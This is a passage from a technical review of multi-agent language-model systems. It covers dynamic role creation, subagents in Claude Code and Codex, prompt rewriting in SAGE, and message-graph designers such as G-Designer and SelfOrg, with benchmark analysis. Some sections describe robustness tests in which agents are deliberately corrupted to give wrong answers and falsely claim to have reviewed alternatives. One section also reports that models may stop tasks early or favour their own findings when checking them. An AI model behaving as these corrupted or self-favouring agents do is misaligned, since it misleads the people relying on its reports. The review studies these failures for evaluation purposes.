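Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, three times in most of the experiments.

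In one example, the task is to plan a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400, with accommodation that allows pets. The first plan has no transport and doesn't account for the pet. EvoAgent creates an accommodation expert, which finds a pet-friendly apartment, and a transport expert, which adds a flight. It also proposes a hotel expert but discards it for duplicating the accommodation expert. The final plan combines the apartment and the flight.

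Yuan and colleagues describe this as evolution. In a standard evolutionary algorithm, crossover combines parts of two parents, mutation makes random changes, and selection keeps the candidates that perform best. EvoAgent uses these terms more loosely:

| Operation | What EvoAgent does |
|---|---|
| Crossover | Looks for skills that earlier agents lacked and updates them |
| Mutation | Makes the new expert different from earlier ones while keeping it able to do the task |
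| Selection | Asks a language model whether the expert is distinct and likely to help |

Crossover and mutation are two instructions in the same prompt, so a single call carries out both. Selection resembles MetaGen's novelty check, except that a language model also evaluates whether the role would be useful. Selection doesn't measure how well an expert performs.

The check matters most when EvoAgent creates several experts at once, because they tend to be similar. With three experts per round, the check raised the average share of common-sense requirements that travel plans met from 62.7% to 66.8%. Without it, EvoAgent sometimes created unsuitable experts, such as a nutritionist whose detailed meal plans made the input too long for the model to produce a final answer. Yuan and colleagues report gains on several other benchmarks, mostly with models from 2023.

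*EvoMAS* (2026) follows the evolutionary idea more closely. Each mutation changes only one kind of component, such as prompts, backbones, tools or links. Crossover takes the whole topology from one parent team and combines prompts, models and tools from both. Both operations use feedback from running the teams, and the system stores changes that worked on earlier tasks.

*Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to scientific computing. Mimosa generates a team for each task, gives each agent a prompt and a set of tools, and revises the team after a language model judges the results. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it completed 43.1% of the tasks in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis problems, and beat both single agents and fixed teams. Some models gained more from the revisions than others, so a better team design may not help every model.

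### Subagents in deployed products

Commercial systems also create agents while they work. A lead agent divides the task, writes instructions for several subagents and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls such a system an agent swarm if the lead agent creates the subagents at run time, gives them different roles, models, tools and contexts, and lets them work in parallel.

*ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for lead agents, defines a new subagent by its system prompt, its model, its tools and the folders it may use. MetaGen's five-part role includes neither a model nor folders. Both matter in a product, where a subagent may need a cheaper model or could damage files. The benchmark scores only the lead agent's final answer, so a lead agent can fail even if all its subagents report correctly.

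Anthropic, which develops Claude, built its Research feature this way in 2025. A lead agent plans the search and creates subagents that investigate different aspects of the question in parallel. In a post that June, Anthropic's engineers explained that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits to its task. Early versions of the lead agent created as many as 50 subagents for simple queries.

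Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, separates a subagent's role from its task. The role is a system prompt, usually from a stored file, and the task is a message Claude writes when it hands over the work. According to Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026, a normal subagent starts with its system prompt, Claude's message and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions. It doesn't see the earlier conversation or the files Claude has already read.

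Suppose a user has explained that a program must keep working with an old database. If Claude sends a subagent to rewrite the login page without mentioning this, the subagent may never find out. Claude can avoid the problem by starting a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation. Claude doesn't need to write as careful a message for a fork, but the fork also inherits any mistaken assumptions in the conversation.

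In *AOrchestra* (2026), a research system that automates the creation of subagents, the handover template has fields for the task, the context, the original question, the available tools and the number of steps left. In the version for command-line tasks, the context covers earlier attempts, and the template includes an instruction to repeat what worked and avoid what failed. The lead agent can therefore respond to a failure by changing the information it gives the next subagent, without inventing a new kind of expert.

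Claude decides when to use a stored subagent partly from its written description, much as Symphony-Coord matches a subtask to an agent's stated capabilities. Claude can also choose the subagent's model. By default, Claude Code runs at most 20 subagents at once, and subagents can create their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar design. Subagents became generally available in March 2026, and Willison noted in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* that they closely resembled those in Claude Code. Users can save custom agents, each with its own instructions and model. In OpenAI's code review example, one agent explores the program, another looks for errors and security risks, and a third checks documentation. OpenAI advises keeping such agents "narrow and opinionated", with one clear job each.

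Claude Code can also plan the work of a whole team through dynamic workflows, which Anthropic launched in May 2026. Claude writes a program that creates the subagents, gives them their prompts and controls what happens to their results. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes runs with tens to hundreds of subagents. The program might assign one agent to each file, send every finding to another agent for checking, and repeat until a round produces no new findings.

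Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for dividing work this way. In a long conversation, Claude may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It may favour its own findings when asked to check them. It may also lose track of the original instructions as the system summarises earlier messages. Subagents have shorter contexts and narrower goals, which should reduce all three problems. But a checker that uses the same underlying model as the agent it checks may still miss the same errors.

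Users can read the program before it runs and save it afterwards as a command. A saved workflow resembles MetaGen's role cache, except that a person decides what to keep. Saving also turns a query-level workflow into a task-level one, since the same program then runs on new inputs. Anthropic's example is a code review that a team repeats for every new branch.

Claude Code's experimental agent teams feature is meant for work that needs discussion, and lets agents message one another directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* suggests a team for designing a small tool, with one agent on user experience, one on technical architecture and one playing devil's advocate. If the user doesn't specify a number, Claude decides how many agents the task needs. Anthropic warns that teams use far more tokens than a single session, and recommends a single session or subagents for sequential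 work and for edits to the same file.

In these products, the lead agent's prompt and general training determine how it delegates. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model specifically to delegate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), creating a subagent is one of the actions the model learns through reinforcement learning. The training uses a measure called Critical Steps to discourage subagents that only appear to speed up the work. Moonshot reports runs with up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6.

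These figures describe team size, not the quality of the instructions. Product documentation shows that developers now rely on lead agents to write instructions at run time, but it contains no tests of those instructions against a good stored prompt. Much of the benefit could come from parallel work and shorter contexts, which a team with fixed roles can also provide.

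## Rewriting existing role prompts from the agents' own answers

A system can also keep its existing roles and revise their prompts for each question. This requires evidence about which prompts to change and what to add. If several agents have already tried the question, the system can look for the one whose approach seems to be working and pass that approach on to the others.

*Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Quamar, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, a system built on this idea. It needs no training and no questions with known answers.

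### How SAGE chooses a donor

For each question, SAGE draws four roles at random from a pool of nine, which includes an algebraic solver, a multiple-choice strategist and a sceptical verifier. Each role's prompt names a speciality and lists a few priorities, such as defining variables clearly.

The four agents first answer independently. SAGE then gives each answer y the score

ρ(y) = q(y) + 0.5 · z(y)

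Here q(y) is the share of the team, including the agent itself, that gave the same answer. The second term, z(y), measures prefix consistency. SAGE deletes the last 40% of the agent's response and asks the agent to complete the rest. z(y) is 1 if the agent reaches the same answer again and 0 otherwise.

One of the paper's examples asks for a translation of "Kevin is introduced to José by Wilma" into logical notation. The correct option is D, but the agents answered A, D, C and C. The paper doesn't give their prefix results, so suppose that every agent except the algebraic solver repeated its answer:

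| Agent | Answer | q | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic solver | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Multiple-choice strategist | D | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sceptical verifier | C | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Geometry specialist | C | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |

In a team of four, repeating an answer adds as much to the score as agreement from two other agents. The wrong answer, C, still comes first here.

In the next step, reciprocal review, the minority has a chance to change this. SAGE separates the top two agents from the other two, and each agent swaps answers with both agents in the other group. After reading a peer's answer, an agent keeps or edits its own. SAGE scores these answers with the same formula, keeps each agent's best one and makes the agent with the highest score the "strategy donor". In the actual run, the sceptical verifier changed its answer to D in both of its reviews and became the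 donor.

This is weak evidence that the verifier's role prompt suits the question. The verifier answered C under that prompt and switched to D only after reading another agent's answer. During reviews, all the agents follow a shared critic prompt instead of their own role prompts. SAGE checks the new answer's prefix consistency under the original role prompt, but it can still credit a prompt with an answer that the prompt didn't produce.

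### Rewriting without the question

SAGE then rewrites the prompts of the other three agents. Each agent's backbone receives the agent's prompt and the donor's, with instructions to keep the agent's identity and speciality while adding useful general habits from the donor. This input doesn't include the question or any answers.

This restriction prevents the rewriter from copying a wrong answer into an agent's standing instructions, where it could influence every later step. It also means any benefit must come from general advice, not a leaked solution. In the example, the algebraic solver had confused Kevin with José, and its new prompt included the relevant advice "Double-check variable assignments for logical consistency". In the next round it changed its answer from A to D, even though both answers it read were C.

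However, the rewriter can't identify which part of the donor's approach helped. For the rolling circle problem, it could pass on the donor's habit of checking for hidden conditions, but nothing would lead it to write "trace the path of the circle's centre".

The question therefore affects the new prompts only through the choice of donor. With nine roles, there are 72 ordered pairs of donor and recipient, so a designer could write and test all 72 prompts in advance for a given backbone. SAGE would then work much like a router choosing from a fixed pool.

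### The message graph and the final vote

The agents next revise their answers for up to three rounds. In each round, an agent reads the answers of up to two agents with strictly higher scores. The top agent reviews its own answer first, and the others follow in order of score, so they read answers that their peers have already updated. SAGE then recalculates the scores and rebuilds the graph.

With N agents and at most K incoming messages each, the number of messages per round is at most

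KN − K(K + 1)/2

For N = 4 and K = 2, this gives 5 links. The scores in the table would produce only 4, because the two top agents are tied and SAGE doesn't link agents with equal scores. The other two agents would each read two answers of C.

Agents never send messages to higher-scoring agents, so a correct agent with a low score can't correct the leader within a round. It can do so only during the reviews, or later if the ranking changes.

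The final vote covers the initial answers, one reviewed answer per agent and the answers from every round. Each counts as 1 vote, or 1.5 if it came from the leader at that stage. An agent that never changes its answer can therefore vote for it five times. In the example, the agents split two to two after the third round, but D won the full vote by 12.0 to 8.5. SAGE answered this question correctly in all three runs, and a version without rewriting did so in one of three.

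### Results on small models

Quamar and colleagues tested SAGE on six benchmarks with Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) and Ministral-3-3B (late 2025). The best competing multi-agent method on both models was MAD-M², a form of debate that hides earlier messages likely to be wrong.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 53.64% | 67.54% |
| MAD-M² | 53.40% | 73.79% |
| SAGE without rewriting | 56.21% | 72.90% |
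| SAGE with a random donor | 56.72% | – |
| SAGE, voting on the last round only | 57.52% | 74.72% |
| SAGE | 58.31% | 75.08% |

Rewriting added 2.10 points on Qwen and 2.18 on Ministral, or 45% and 29% of SAGE's gain over a single call, so most of the gain came from the other steps. On Ministral, however, SAGE beat MAD-M² only with the rewriting.

The comparison with and without rewriting is the most informative in the paper, because the two versions differ only in three calls and the new prompts. Choosing the donor at random is a useful control because it produces similar prompts without using the agents' answers, and it added just 0.51 points. Choosing the donor from the answers scored higher on all six benchmarks than choosing it at random, which suggests that the choice matters and that extra instructions alone explain little of the gain. But each average comes from three runs, and the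 random-donor average varied by about a point between runs.

The comparison with a single call is much less fair. SAGE can make up to 51 calls per question:

| Stage | Maximum calls |
|---|---|
| Initial answers and prefix checks | 8 |
| Reviews and prefix checks | 16 |
| Prompt rewriting | 3 |
| Three rounds of revision and prefix checks | 24 |

According to the appendix, both single-model baselines, with and without a chain-of-thought instruction, use one call. The paper includes no self-consistency baseline or other test that gives a single model an equal number of samples. The multi-agent baselines also use different numbers of calls. G-Designer, with four agents, three rounds and a final synthesis, needs only about 13.

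SAGE's advantage was least reliable on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of the GPQA science questions. With Ministral, it scored 44.28%, while MAD-M² scored 47.98%. In a separate test of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, SAGE beat a single call by 1.2 to 5.0 points at every size on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. On GPQA-Diamond, it gained 8.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters but fell below a single call at 3 and 32 billion.

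The choice of donors offers one explanation. If roles made no difference, each would become the donor on 25% of the questions where it was on the team. With Qwen on MATH, the algebraic solver did so on 32% and the multiple-choice strategist on 16%. The strategist's low share makes sense because MATH problems have no answer choices. On GPQA-Diamond, neither model significantly favoured any role. Most of the agents' answers there were wrong, so agreement among them was a poor guide. The preferences that did appear didn't always fit the task. With Ministral, the multiple-choice strategist became the donor on 32% of GSM-Hard problems, which also have no answer choices.

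Quamar and colleagues also built a nine-agent team with three agents on each of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ministral-3-3B and Phi-4-mini. It averaged 82.5% on GSM8K and MMLU, compared with 85.1% for nine Ministral agents and a mean of 77.7% across the three uniform teams. A mixed team is therefore a reasonable choice if nobody knows which model is best, but a designer who does know would do better to use that model throughout. This test used a single run.

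### What agreement and prefix consistency can detect

Prefix consistency comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026). They cut off responses after 75% of their length and found that models reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Ministral-3-14B reproduced 77.3% of its correct answers and 26.1% of its wrong ones. The gap held for all five models and four benchmarks but varied in size, and for Nemotron-2-9B on difficult science questions the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%.

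These rates determine when the signal can overcome a wrong majority. Let r_C and r_W be the rates at which a model reproduces correct and wrong answers, and let π be the share of its attempts that are correct. If only two answers are possible and the model makes many attempts, a vote weighted by prefix consistency picks the correct answer when

π · r_C > (1 − π) · r_W, or π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

The correct answer wins if it appears in more than about 25% of attempts with the Ministral figures, or about 45% with the Nemotron figures. In an ordinary majority vote, it must appear in more than 50%.

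SAGE has only four initial answers, and its models are much smaller than the 9 to 120 billion parameter models that Iwase and colleagues tested. It also cuts responses at 60%. On the rolling circle problem, an agent that divided 6πr by 2πr before the cut will probably reach 3 again. Prefix consistency can expose an unstable answer, but it can miss a mistake that the model repeats as reliably as a correct step.

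Agreement can also favour a shared mistake, as it can in MADC and EvolveRouter. If three agents answer 3 and one correctly answers 4, the correct agent scores at most 0.75 before the reviews, while the other three score at least 0.75 even if none of them repeats its own answer.

The paper's corrupted-agent test examines a milder problem. In a team of nine Qwen2.5-1.5B agents, three replaced the final answer in every message with a wrong one and claimed to have reviewed the alternatives. SAGE beat SelfOrg, another system that rebuilds its message graph each round, on all five benchmarks, with its largest leads on AQuA (5.8 points) and MATH (4.3). But in the main experiment, with four agents and no corruption, SAGE led by 6.5 points on AQuA and 5.6 on MATH. The test therefore doesn't show that corruption harms SAGE less than it harms SelfOrg.

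The attack was also fairly easy to detect. Each corrupted agent received its own wrong answer, so the three often disagreed. They also kept most of their original reasoning, and the attack didn't alter the prefix checks. As a result, an agent completing its response would often return to its original answer and fail the check. Three agents promoting the same wrong answer with matching arguments would be a harder test.

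### Tracing failures to a role

A different approach is to collect failures over many questions and rewrite the prompts of the roles responsible. EvolveRouter does this for agents in a pool. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does it for teams that work together over several rounds, with an aggregator that summarises the messages after each round.

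Their method gives credit to both roles and rounds. For role i in round t, a model scores the quality of the message, q(i, t), and its contribution to the group, p(i, t). The role's credit for the round is

c(i, t) = λ · q(i, t) + (1 − λ) · p(i, t)

and its overall credit is the average over all rounds. If λ = 0.5 and a role scores 0.8 and 0.4 in the first round and 0.6 and 0.2 in the second, its credits are 0.6 and 0.4, for an average of 0.5. The credit for a round is the score of the aggregator's summary.

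The experiments used a simpler version. A model given the correct answer scored each agent's final-round answer from 0 to 5 and gave each wrong answer one of eight labels, such as a lack of knowledge or a misread question. The system then summarised the failures of the two weakest roles and rewrote their prompts to address them. It also tracked how often the aggregator was wrong when at least one agent was right, and rewrote the aggregator's prompt for rounds where this happened often.

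Because this method uses known answers, it can detect an error that the whole team shares, which SAGE can't. It can also find the point where a team loses a correct answer. But it needs 100 labelled questions for each dataset, and it produces one set of prompts for all later questions, so it can't adapt the prompts to an unusual question at run time.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two multi-agent frameworks, four benchmarks and three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best results came from LLaMA-3-8B in a debate, where accuracy rose from 55.1% to 64.6% on medical exam questions and from 68.8% to 74.8% on MMLU. Accuracy fell in four of the 24 comparisons, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The method starts from prompts that MIPRO, a general prompt optimiser, has already improved, and it scored below MIPRO alone in six comparisons. Some of the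 gains may come from clearer formatting, because the scoring counted an answer without a readable option letter as wrong. Gemma-7B began at 11.5% on GPQA in one framework, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The breakdown of changed answers is more encouraging, as the new prompts corrected 11% of answers and spoiled 5%, while MIPRO corrected 7% and spoiled 7%. However, a separate run on 500 MMLU questions showed no substantial improvement. The evaluator attributed 123 of the 221 remaining errors to missing or misused knowledge. A new prompt can't easily supply facts that the model lacks, though it can instruct the model to read the question more carefully.

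Low credit doesn't prove that a role's prompt is at fault, either. An agent may give a wrong final answer because another agent misled it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, measured how well models could find the earliest step that caused a team to fail:

| Model | Right agent, short records | Right step, short records | Right agent, long records | Right step, long records |
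|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 12.7% | 46.4% | 0.0% |

The short records averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29. Even strong 2026 models identified the right step in only about half of the short records and a third of the long ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that every method it tested was much better at naming the agent than the step.

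Collecting failures over 100 questions should reduce the effect of random mistakes in attribution. It won't help if the evaluator regularly blames the wrong role, for example because that role reports errors that began elsewhere.

### Scoring the wording of a role

Lu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *MorphAgent*, use the text of the role descriptions themselves as evidence. The agents start with nearly identical descriptions, which they call profiles, and rewrite them for up to five rounds before starting the task. Three scores guide the changes:

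- **Role clarity** rewards complex grammar, varied vocabulary and words related to skills.
- **Role differentiation** rises as the profiles become less similar. The system converts each profile into a vector and averages 1 − cos(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all pairs of agents, then rescales the result.
- **Task-role alignment** combines the similarity between the profiles and the task with a comparison of the task's difficulty and the agents' apparent ability.

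The last score estimates an agent's ability from its wording:

ability(p) = ½ · [1 + cos(p, capable) − cos(p, limited)]

Here "capable" is the average vector of words such as "expert" and "senior", and "limited" is the average vector of words such as "novice" and "trainee", so an agent can raise its estimated ability by calling itself an expert.

The scores can show that two agents have nearly the same role or that a profile is unrelated to the task, but they don't measure how well an agent performs its role, because none of them uses the agent's answers. In one example, a profile grew from "collaborative agent with unique perspective" into a long paragraph about medical incidents and ethical dilemmas. Its clarity score rose from 0.42 to 0.73 and its alignment score from 0.36 to 0.67, but these increases don't show whether the agent's answers improved. Once the task begins, agents also revise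 their profiles using the results of their actions, which gives them some evidence beyond the profiles' wording.

The table gives accuracy on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when different scores guided the profiles:

| Scores used | GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.67% | 38.33% |
| Clarity | 50.00% | 39.33% |
| Differentiation | 41.66% | 37.00% |
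| Alignment | 49.66% | 35.33% |
| All three | 52.00% | 43.33% |

Using all three scores together improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance by 5 points but GPT-4o-mini's by only 1.3. Using differentiation alone lowered GPT-4o-mini's performance by 9 points, which suggests a risk for systems such as MetaGen that favour roles for being different.

MorphAgent's advantage was clearest when each agent had an 80% chance of failing to respond. It scored 40.1% to 54.0%, depending on the task, while the competing systems scored 1.4% to 19.5%. MorphAgent has no central coordinator whose failure could stop the team, which may explain this result better than the profile scores do.

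## Changing which agents hear which

SAGE also rebuilds its message graph before each round, so that agents read only peers with higher scores. The graph can determine whether a role has any effect, because a critic that spots a mistake helps only if the solver or the judge reads the criticism. The same links can also spread mistakes, because an agent that reads a wrong answer may adopt it.

### Four agents and three graphs

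Suppose a solver, a programmer, a critic and a judge work on the rolling circle problem. The solver answers 3, and the critic can identify the correct answer, 4. Each time one agent's output enters another agent's prompt, it counts as one message.

| Graph | Messages per round | Who reads the critic | Who reads the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: solver, programmer, critic, judge | 3 | Judge | Programmer |
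| Star, with the judge at the centre | 6 | Judge | Judge |
| Complete graph | 12 | Everyone else | Everyone else |

In the chain, the solver never sees the critic's output, and the critic sees only what the programmer passes on. In the star, the judge reads the other three agents' outputs and replies to each agent. The solver sees the criticism only if the judge repeats it. If the judge accepts the wrong answer, 3, it sends that answer back to all the others. In the complete graph, the solver reads the criticism directly, but the solver's mistake also reaches every other agent immediately.

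With n agents, the three graphs need n − 1, 2(n − 1) and n(n − 1) messages per round. For 20 agents, that makes 19, 38 and 380.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *G-Designer*, tested how far a fault spreads by giving one of five agents a harmful system prompt. On MMLU, accuracy fell by as much as 11 points in simple graphs such as the chain and the complete graph, but by only 0.3 points with G-Designer, which draws a new graph for each question. They say G-Designer detects the corrupted agent during training and cuts its links. An agent that goes wrong only after training would be a harder test.

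### Graphs from a trained generator

G-Designer starts with a fixed set of agents and decides how to link them:

1. A small text encoder turns each agent's backbone, role and tools into a vector, and does the same for the question.
2. The system arranges the agents in a simple starting graph, which was a chain in the experiments, and adds a node for the question with links to every agent.
3. A graph neural network updates each node's vector using those of its neighbours.
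4. For each pair of agents, another small network reads both agents' vectors and the question's, then outputs the probability of a link.
5. A last step simplifies the graph while keeping it close to the proposed links and the starting chain.

Like MasRouter, G-Designer learns by policy gradient. It trains on 40 or 80 questions with known answers. For the simple task of writing a function to measure a string's length, it kept only two of the five agents, an algorithm designer and a programmer, with the designer sending its output to the programmer.

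ARG-Designer, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Assemble Your Crew*, introduced, chooses the team and its links together. It picks a role from a pool, decides which earlier agents the new one should read, and repeats until it picks an end marker. The probability of a graph G for question Q and role pool R is

P(G | Q, R) = Πᵢ [P(vᵢ | earlier graph, Q, R) · Πⱼ P(eⱼᵢ | vᵢ, earlier graph, Q)]

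where vᵢ is the i-th agent and eⱼᵢ is the decision whether to link an earlier agent j to it. For example, the generator might choose a path tracer first with probability 0.6, a judge next with probability 0.5, a link between them with probability 0.9 and the end marker with probability 0.8. The probability of this two-agent team is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216.

ARG-Designer's generator picks roles by comparing vectors, so it doesn't need retraining when designers add a role. After Li and colleagues added a lawyer to the pool of roles, the generator put the lawyer at the centre of the team for a question about contract law.

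To create training examples, the researchers ran teams of standard shapes on 40 or 60 questions and kept the teams that succeeded. They then removed agents and links and kept the smaller teams that still succeeded. This teaches the generator to build small teams, but almost any team can solve an easy question, so success doesn't show that the roles or links suited the question.

Both papers report averages over the same six benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and programming:

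| Method | G-Designer paper, GPT-4 (November 2023) | ARG-Designer paper, GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 81.65% | 80.80% |
| Self-consistency | 84.75% | 83.91% |
| Chain | 82.92% | 84.53% |
| Star | 82.07% | – |
| Complete graph | 86.55% | 82.16% |
| Debate | 87.01% | 87.53% |
| G-Designer | 89.84% | 90.04% |
| ARG-Designer | – | 92.78% |

The complete graph beat the chain by 3.6 points in one paper and lost to it by 2.4 in the other, so the ranking of fixed graphs was not stable even on the same benchmarks. ARG-Designer's lead over G-Designer is also less certain on some benchmarks than on others. The MMLU test had only 153 questions, and ARG-Designer answered four more of them correctly than G-Designer did.

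The single-model baselines look weak. With chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 75.5% on HumanEval in the first paper and GPT-4o scored 74.7% in the second, but an older GPT-4 had scored 83.5% in the AgentVerse experiments. Part of the apparent gain from using multiple agents may therefore come from how the researchers prompted or scored the single model.

Both papers also tested their generators without the question as input. ARG-Designer's average on three benchmarks fell from 91.88% to 89.77%, well above the 78.02% for one call, so most of its gain didn't depend on fitting the team to the question. G-Designer depended more on the question. Its GSM8K score fell from 95.0% to 90.3%, losing about half of its gain over one call, and its MMLU score fell from 84.5% to 81.3%, slightly below the score for one call.

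The savings in tokens vary. MetaGen's token comparison lists 8.5 million for G-Designer and 9.8 million for the complete graph, which match the G-Designer paper's figures for GSM8K. On the same benchmark, ARG-Designer used 4.1 million, about half as many as G-Designer. Without its second training stage, which uses smaller teams, ARG-Designer used 6.25 million and was 0.3 points more accurate. *HyperAgent* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reduces messages by linking whole groups of agents that share a subtask instead of pairs. It reports the same GSM8K accuracy as the G-Designer paper, 95.07%, with 25% lower token use.

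A generator trained on a few dozen questions may depend heavily on which questions were used. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained graphs on different random sets of tasks. Accuracy varied widely between the sets, and adding more random tasks didn't reliably improve it. Under their measure, a task is useful only if some candidate graphs solve it and others fail. They studied a single graph for a whole set of tasks, but the same problem could affect generators that produce a graph for each question.

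### Rebuilding the graph from the current answers

*Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) argues that even one graph per question is too rigid, because the same agent can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The paper's system, SelfOrg, builds the graph after the agents have answered, using what they wrote, and needs no training or judge.

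A text encoder turns each response into a vector rₙ. An agent's contribution score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the average of all the vectors:

ψₙ = cos(rₙ, r_avg)

This score approximates the agent's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a member adds to a group's value. Here, a group's value is its similarity to the average response, so an agent scores well by giving a typical response, whether or not it is correct.

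Agent n reads agent m only if m has a higher score and their responses are similar enough. In the standard version, each agent can read at most its two most similar peers. The agents then answer again in order, starting with the highest scorer. After up to three rounds, SelfOrg calculates a weighted average, or centroid, of the responses:

r_centroid = Σ ψₙrₙ / Σ ψₙ

It returns the existing response whose vector is closest to this centroid.

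Suppose three agents answer 3 to the rolling circle problem and one correctly answers 4, with simplified vectors of (1, 0) for the first three and (0, 1) for the fourth. The average is (0.75, 0.25), so the agents that answered 3 score 0.95 and the one that answered 4 scores 0.32. Weighting by these scores moves the centroid to (0.9, 0.1), which reduces the correct agent's influence from a quarter to a tenth. None of the other agents reads the correct agent's answer, because it has the lowest score. SelfOrg returns 3 if no agent changes its answer.

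Tastan and colleagues expect correct answers to cluster and mistakes to scatter. If an agent is right with probability p and gives wrong answer k with probability pₖ, two independent agents agree on the right answer with probability p² and on a wrong one with probability Σ pₖ². With p = 0.4 and six equally likely mistakes, these probabilities are 0.16 and 0.06. If the agents give the same tempting wrong answer 60% of the time, they agree on it with probability 0.36. The mistakes did scatter in 100 attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B at one arithmetic problem, but the rolling circle problem is difficult because one mistake is so tempting.

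Hearing the typical answer helps an agent when that answer is right. In one experiment, reading the highest scorer's response raised an agent's chance of solving the task from 49% to 69%.

SelfOrg's results on three models, averaged over seven benchmarks for the smallest and eight for the others, were:

| Backbone (all 2024) | One call | Best other multi-agent system | SelfOrg |
|---|---|---|---|
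| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.24% | 37.82% | 45.05% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.76% | 67.31% | 70.19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.82% | 66.86% | 68.95% |

G-Designer scored only 33.47% on the smallest model, so its success with GPT-4 didn't carry over. SelfOrg's advantage over a single model call shrank to 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-72B. The main comparison has no self-consistency baseline, which is a serious omission for a method that favours the most typical response.

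Teaming a strong agent with weaker ones can also reduce accuracy. On AQuA, a SelfOrg team of four different models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored 66.14%. This was better than picking one of the models at random (53.94%) but worse than using the best one, Qwen2.5-7B, alone (76.38%).

### Repairing the team while it runs

Some systems change the graph in response to failures. MetaGen, for example, can switch off or swap a link when an attempt fails its checks. *MAS²* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a separate team of three agents. A generator drafts a workflow for the question, an implementer configures it and a rectifier corrects it. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the rectifier monitors the running workflow and any feedback from its environment, and issues corrections before the work is finished. Each agent receives its own training.

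Wang and colleagues report maximum gains of 19.6% over other multi-agent systems on tasks such as research and programming, and 15.1% with backbone models not seen in training.

*HiVA* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with one agent and lets the team grow. In each iteration, HiVA routes the task through some of its agents, and an aggregator combines their output. A language model turns feedback on the result into written criticism, which HiVA passes backwards from the aggregator to the agents that contributed. Each agent can then revise its prompt and tools. It can also add or remove an agent that reads its output, send its output straight to the aggregator, or keep its links unchanged.

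With Qwen2.5-72B, HiVA averaged 89.2% on eight benchmarks, compared with 82.6% for a single call to the model and 87.4% for MaAS, the best competing system. Some of HiVA's feedback comes from checking its answer against the correct one. Tests can provide similar feedback for code, but it isn't available for most new questions.

HiVA scored 81.2% on the MATH benchmark, below the 82.7% scored by a single call. In one failure, the first agent made a sign error while working with a polynomial, and a second agent corrected it. Two more agents were assigned to verify the result, but one agreed with the first agent and the other with the second. The aggregator couldn't resolve the conflict and gave no final answer. More links between agents would not necessarily have helped, because the correct answer had already reached the aggregator.

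### Whether links or prompts matter more

Tang and colleagues found that HiVA's average score on three benchmarks fell from 87.8% to 83.7% when it couldn't revise the links between its agents, and to 82.2% when it couldn't revise the agents' prompts and tools. The difference between the two drops is small.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, studied the question in more detail with MASS, a task-level method that produces one design for each benchmark. MASS first improves the prompts of small building blocks, such as a debate or an agent that reviews its own work. It then tries ten combinations of the blocks, favouring the blocks that helped most, and finally improves all the prompts in the best combination together. The prompts include worked examples as well as instructions.

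With Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), MASS averaged 78.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for chain of thought, 68.2% for self-consistency and 70.3% for debate. Zhou and colleagues credit the three stages with gains of about 6%, 3% and 2%. The 6% compares the best building block with a single agent whose prompt they had also improved, so it includes the benefit of moving from one agent to several. The gains are therefore not evidence that prompts contributed more than twice as much as links.

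The other MASS results make a stronger case for starting with prompts. On MATH, improving one agent's prompt raised accuracy more per token than adding agents with default prompts. On HotpotQA, debate was the only building block that improved on a single agent, by about 3%, and the search for a good combination of blocks worked less well when MASS skipped the first round of prompt improvement.

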